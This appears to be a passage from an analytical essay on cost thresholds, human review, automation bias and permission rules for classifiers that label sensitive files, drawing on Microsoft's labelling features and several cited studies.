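| Label | Flag | Files | Share that are sensitive | Block if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 7,690 | 93.6% | 0.07 false alarms |
| No | Yes | 59,310 | 18.2% | 4.5 false alarms |
| Yes | No | 10,110 | 7.9% | 11.6 false alarms |
| No | No | 922,890 | 0.13% | 768 false alarms |

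The harm from a miss also differs between files. If a false alarm still wastes five minutes, the threshold is 0.5% for a medical record whose exposure is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, and 33% for a list of staff birthdays whose exposure is as bad as losing ten minutes.

Elkan warns against measuring the two losses from different baselines. Suppose an employee loses five minutes whenever the software blocks a file, even when it is right to do so. Blocking a sensitive file then loses five minutes and letting it through loses 100, so the difference is 95 minutes. Using 95 instead of 100 raises the threshold only from 4.8% to 5%, but the error would matter more if each block took longer to deal with.

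The probabilities also depend on where the file came from. In a human resources folder where 20% of files are sensitive, 82% of the classifier's flags would be correct. In a canteen folder where 0.2% are sensitive, only 3.5% of its flags would be correct. Elkan gives a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, assuming nothing else about the files has changed.

All this requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 10% of the files scored at 10% really are sensitive. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds can't guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested this with models that either act automatically or send a case for review, giving a wrong action ten times the cost of a review. For one calibrated model, the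 formula's threshold produced an average cost of 0.248 per case, close to the 0.234 from tuning the threshold on sample data. For a poorly calibrated model, the formula's threshold produced an average cost of 0.99, and correcting the scores reduced that only to 0.79.

Tuning has its own weakness when misses carry a very high penalty, because the sample may contain only a few of them. When the penalty for a wrong action was 100 times the penalty for a review, one model's tuned threshold averaged a penalty of 0.90 per case on new data, compared with 0.59 for the formula.

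### What human review costs

The company could ask people to check the flagged files instead of blocking them all. Checking 67,000 flags at a minute each would take about 1,117 hours, or 28 weeks of full-time work for one person. Reading all million files at the same rate would take 16,667 hours.

A minute is probably too little time for a long document. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people who were asked to check one number against a table took an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three items and 48 seconds on each of the rest.

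The company can save time by reviewing only the uncertain files. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) applies this idea to doctors, who can treat a patient, withhold treatment or order a test first. The paper derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing is worthwhile only between them. Suppose a review takes one minute and is always right, while a false alarm wastes five minutes and a miss wastes 100. If p is the probability that a file should be blocked, allowing it wastes an average of p × 100 minutes and blocking it wastes an average of (1 − p) × 5. A review takes less time than either when p is between 1% and 80%, so people should review the files in that range.

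In the example, the software would block files with both a label and a flag, allow those with neither, and send the 69,420 with only one for review. The review would take 1,157 hours, and the remaining errors would bring the total to about 3,200 hours, compared with 6,860 hours for automatically blocking every file with a label or a flag.

But reviewers make mistakes. The queue contains 11,600 sensitive files, and the company loses 100 minutes for each one a reviewer wrongly clears. If reviewers wrongly cleared more than about 19% of these files, the company would do better to block the whole queue automatically.

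The system in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the cost-based threshold to security alerts, but also escalates an alert that scores slightly below the threshold if the model is very uncertain about it. This reduces misses but makes the queue longer, so a company should include the extra reviews in its costs.

### How people respond to a model's suggestions

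Even a mediocre model can help reviewers work faster and more accurately. In *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review* (2020), McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis asked people to find sensitive information in government documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sensitive documents found and the share of harmless ones left unflagged. Predictions from a simulated classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.7 improved the reviewers' balanced accuracy by 37.9% and their reading speed by 72.2%.

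That average could hide harm on the documents the model gets wrong. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) tested 14 specialists who decide whether documents contain classified information. When a model wrongly suggested "Unclassified" and highlighted the terms behind its decision, the specialists' accuracy on classified excerpts fell by 25% compared with no suggestion. Wrong suggestions without highlighting caused no significant drop, but they came from a different type of model, so the highlighting may not have been the cause.

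False alarms had a different effect in that experiment, where the specialists took longer to recognise an excerpt as harmless if the model had called it classified, presumably because they searched for something that wasn't there. With 49,000 false alarms, those delays could add up to more than the budgeted minute per file.

In a second test with seven specialists and full-length documents, wrong suggestions did not clearly reduce accuracy. But the specialists were more confident when they agreed with a wrong "Unclassified" suggestion than when they correctly rejected one. A company therefore shouldn't use a reviewer's confidence to decide which files need a second look.

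Beck and colleagues studied a much larger group, 2,784 people checking emissions figures that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the suggestions and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for a valid figure. Judging sensitivity is more like catching the second kind of error. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

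Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). An office might see a similar shift if reviewers could clear a file with one click but had to fill in a form to restrict it. There would be fewer false alarms but more misses, which would be a bad trade if a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm.

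People may also search less carefully after a machine has checked something. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of the students worked alone, and the other half searched after a reliable robot had marked the defects it found. The robot missed five defects. Students working after it found an average of 3.3 of these, while students working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at almost the whole board and rated their effort as high, so the students may not have noticed that they were paying less attention. Someone who spot-checks files that the classifier passed could have the same problem.

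A company can measure how often reviewers miss sensitive files by secretly adding known sensitive files to the review queue, some with a wrong "harmless" suggestion, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### Who pays for each error

The formula adds up the harm from both kinds of error as if it all fell on one person. If Copilot reveals a salary, the miss harms the colleague who earns it, while a refusal to summarise a harmless budget inconveniences someone preparing for a meeting. The administrator who sets the threshold may not be affected by either error. However the two errors are weighted, it is unfair to expose one person's illness to save other people a few minutes.

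False alarms may also be concentrated among a few people. Shared evenly among 10,000 employees, 49,000 false alarms would be about five each. But if half of them went to a human resources team of 50, whose harmless job adverts and pay guides resemble sensitive files, each member would get 490 and would probably look for a way round the control.

Complaints about false alarms could also distort the threshold. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people notice a wrong refusal sooner than wrong access. The administrator would hear about many of the 49,000 false alarms and few of the 2,000 misses, and might raise the threshold for that reason alone. Microsoft's testing tool has a similar bias. According to Microsoft's *apply sensitivity label automatically*, an administrator must simulate an automatic labelling policy before turning it on, and can review the files that matched in the simulation.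 Those files can include false alarms but not the sensitive files that the policy missed.

False alarms do less harm when employees can easily correct them. If an employee can correct a wrong label in one minute instead of losing five, the threshold in the example falls from 4.8% to about 1%, so the software can flag many more files. Microsoft's *Automatically label sensitive assets* similarly allows low-confidence classifiers while someone is writing a document, because the writer can reject the label, but generally reserves automatic labelling of stored files for more certain matches.

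The same guidance tells administrators to monitor how often users override labels. This works only if the software records overrides properly. Microsoft's *Known issues with sensitivity labels in Office*, last updated in May 2025, describes a fault that let users accept a recommended label and then lower it without giving the usual justification. Missed cases have no remedy comparable to an override once a colleague has read, for example, someone's salary.

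### Whether staff keep labelling

Staff may stop labelling files once a model does it for them. Microsoft presents this partly as a benefit, telling administrators that "Users no longer need to know about your policies".

If labelling stopped completely in the example, blocking on either signal would be the same as using the classifier alone. Misses would rise from 1,200 to 2,000, while false alarms would fall from 58,310 to 49,000. The company might even be better off if a miss were less than 11.6 times as bad as a false alarm. But these figures assume that the classifier could recognise every type of sensitive file, including files that are sensitive only because of a decision made elsewhere. The company would also lose labels it might use to test or retrain the classifier.

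The nearest evidence on whether people lose the habit comes from medicine, and it conflicts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months after. The study did not assign doctors at random, so seasonal changes or different patients could explain some of the drop.

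*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations beforehand and 27.2% after the AI was withdrawn, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The Norwegian trial also had a before-and-after design, and with so few doctors it could have missed a modest effect.

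Neither result transfers directly to an office. A doctor without AI still has to examine the patient, whereas an employee who trusts the classifier can skip the label entirely. Grudin's account of unrewarded work suggests that many would. Microsoft's option to recommend a label, and in Word to show the passages that prompted it, might keep staff involved. A company could test whether automatic labels discourage manual labeling by introducing them in a random half of its departments and comparing how often staff in each half label new sensitive files themselves.

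### Should a model only be allowed to tighten?

One possible safeguard lets a model add restrictions but never grant permissions. In the example, this means blocking every file with a label or a flag. If the classifier could also overrule labels, it would unblock 9,310 harmless files and expose 800 sensitive ones. On these numbers alone, the safeguard is worthwhile only if exposing one sensitive file is more than 11.6 times as harmful as blocking one harmless file.

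As earlier sections explained, the rule also preserves decisions that a file's content doesn't reveal and stops misleading text from unlocking a labelled file.

Microsoft's default settings are stricter in one respect, because automatic labelling does not replace a label that a person chose, even one that is too weak. If an employee marks a medical file "Public", the classifier can't raise it to "Confidential" unless the administrator allows this. Microsoft's *Override manually applied labels and Remove labels with Auto-labeling* (2026) announced that option for stored files from April 2026. It also announced a second option that breaks the rule by removing a label, and any encryption the label applied, when a file no longer meets the policy's conditions. Both options are off by default.

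The case for removal is strongest where people have labelled too many files. Suppose an old template had put "Confidential" on 30% of the harmless files instead of 1%, while the labels still covered 40% of the sensitive ones. There would be 280,100 labelled files that the classifier didn't flag, and only 800 of them would be sensitive. Keeping them all blocked makes sense only if one miss does more harm than 349 false alarms. Otherwise, the software would be enforcing a mistake in a template, much as software could have enforced the Defense Department's unnecessary limits.

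Someone could approve the removals, but reading every file would take 4,668 hours at a minute each. Reading only a small sample would be risky, because a reviewer who read 300 of the files at random would have a 42% chance of finding none of the 800 sensitive ones. It would be better to have the model list the files whose label came from the template, then ask the department responsible whether it ever meant to restrict them. A person with authority over the files would make the decision.

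Restrictions can also build up from the model's mistakes. If the company rescanned its files with five successive classifiers, each wrongly flagging a different random 5% of harmless files, and never removed a flag, it would block about 23% of the harmless files. The classifiers would probably repeat many of the same errors, so the total would be lower. The company can avoid this buildup by letting a model remove restrictions that a model added, but not those that a person set. Each label would then have to record whether a person or a model applied it.

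If a missing label counts as a refusal and a model can never grant permission, an assistant can use none of the 982,200 unlabelled files in the example until somebody labels them. An employer can resolve this by deciding that staff may use the assistant on any unlabelled file in which the classifier finds nothing sensitive. The employer has then given the permission, and the model only checks whether each file meets the condition. An AI developer can't do the same with a stranger's photographs, because it has no authority to give permission on the photographer's behalf.

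Adding a restriction is not always the cautious choice. If a model hides a psychiatric prescription from an emergency doctor, the patient could receive a drug that interacts dangerously with it. The rule is safest where a wrong refusal only causes delay and someone can quickly reverse the refusal.
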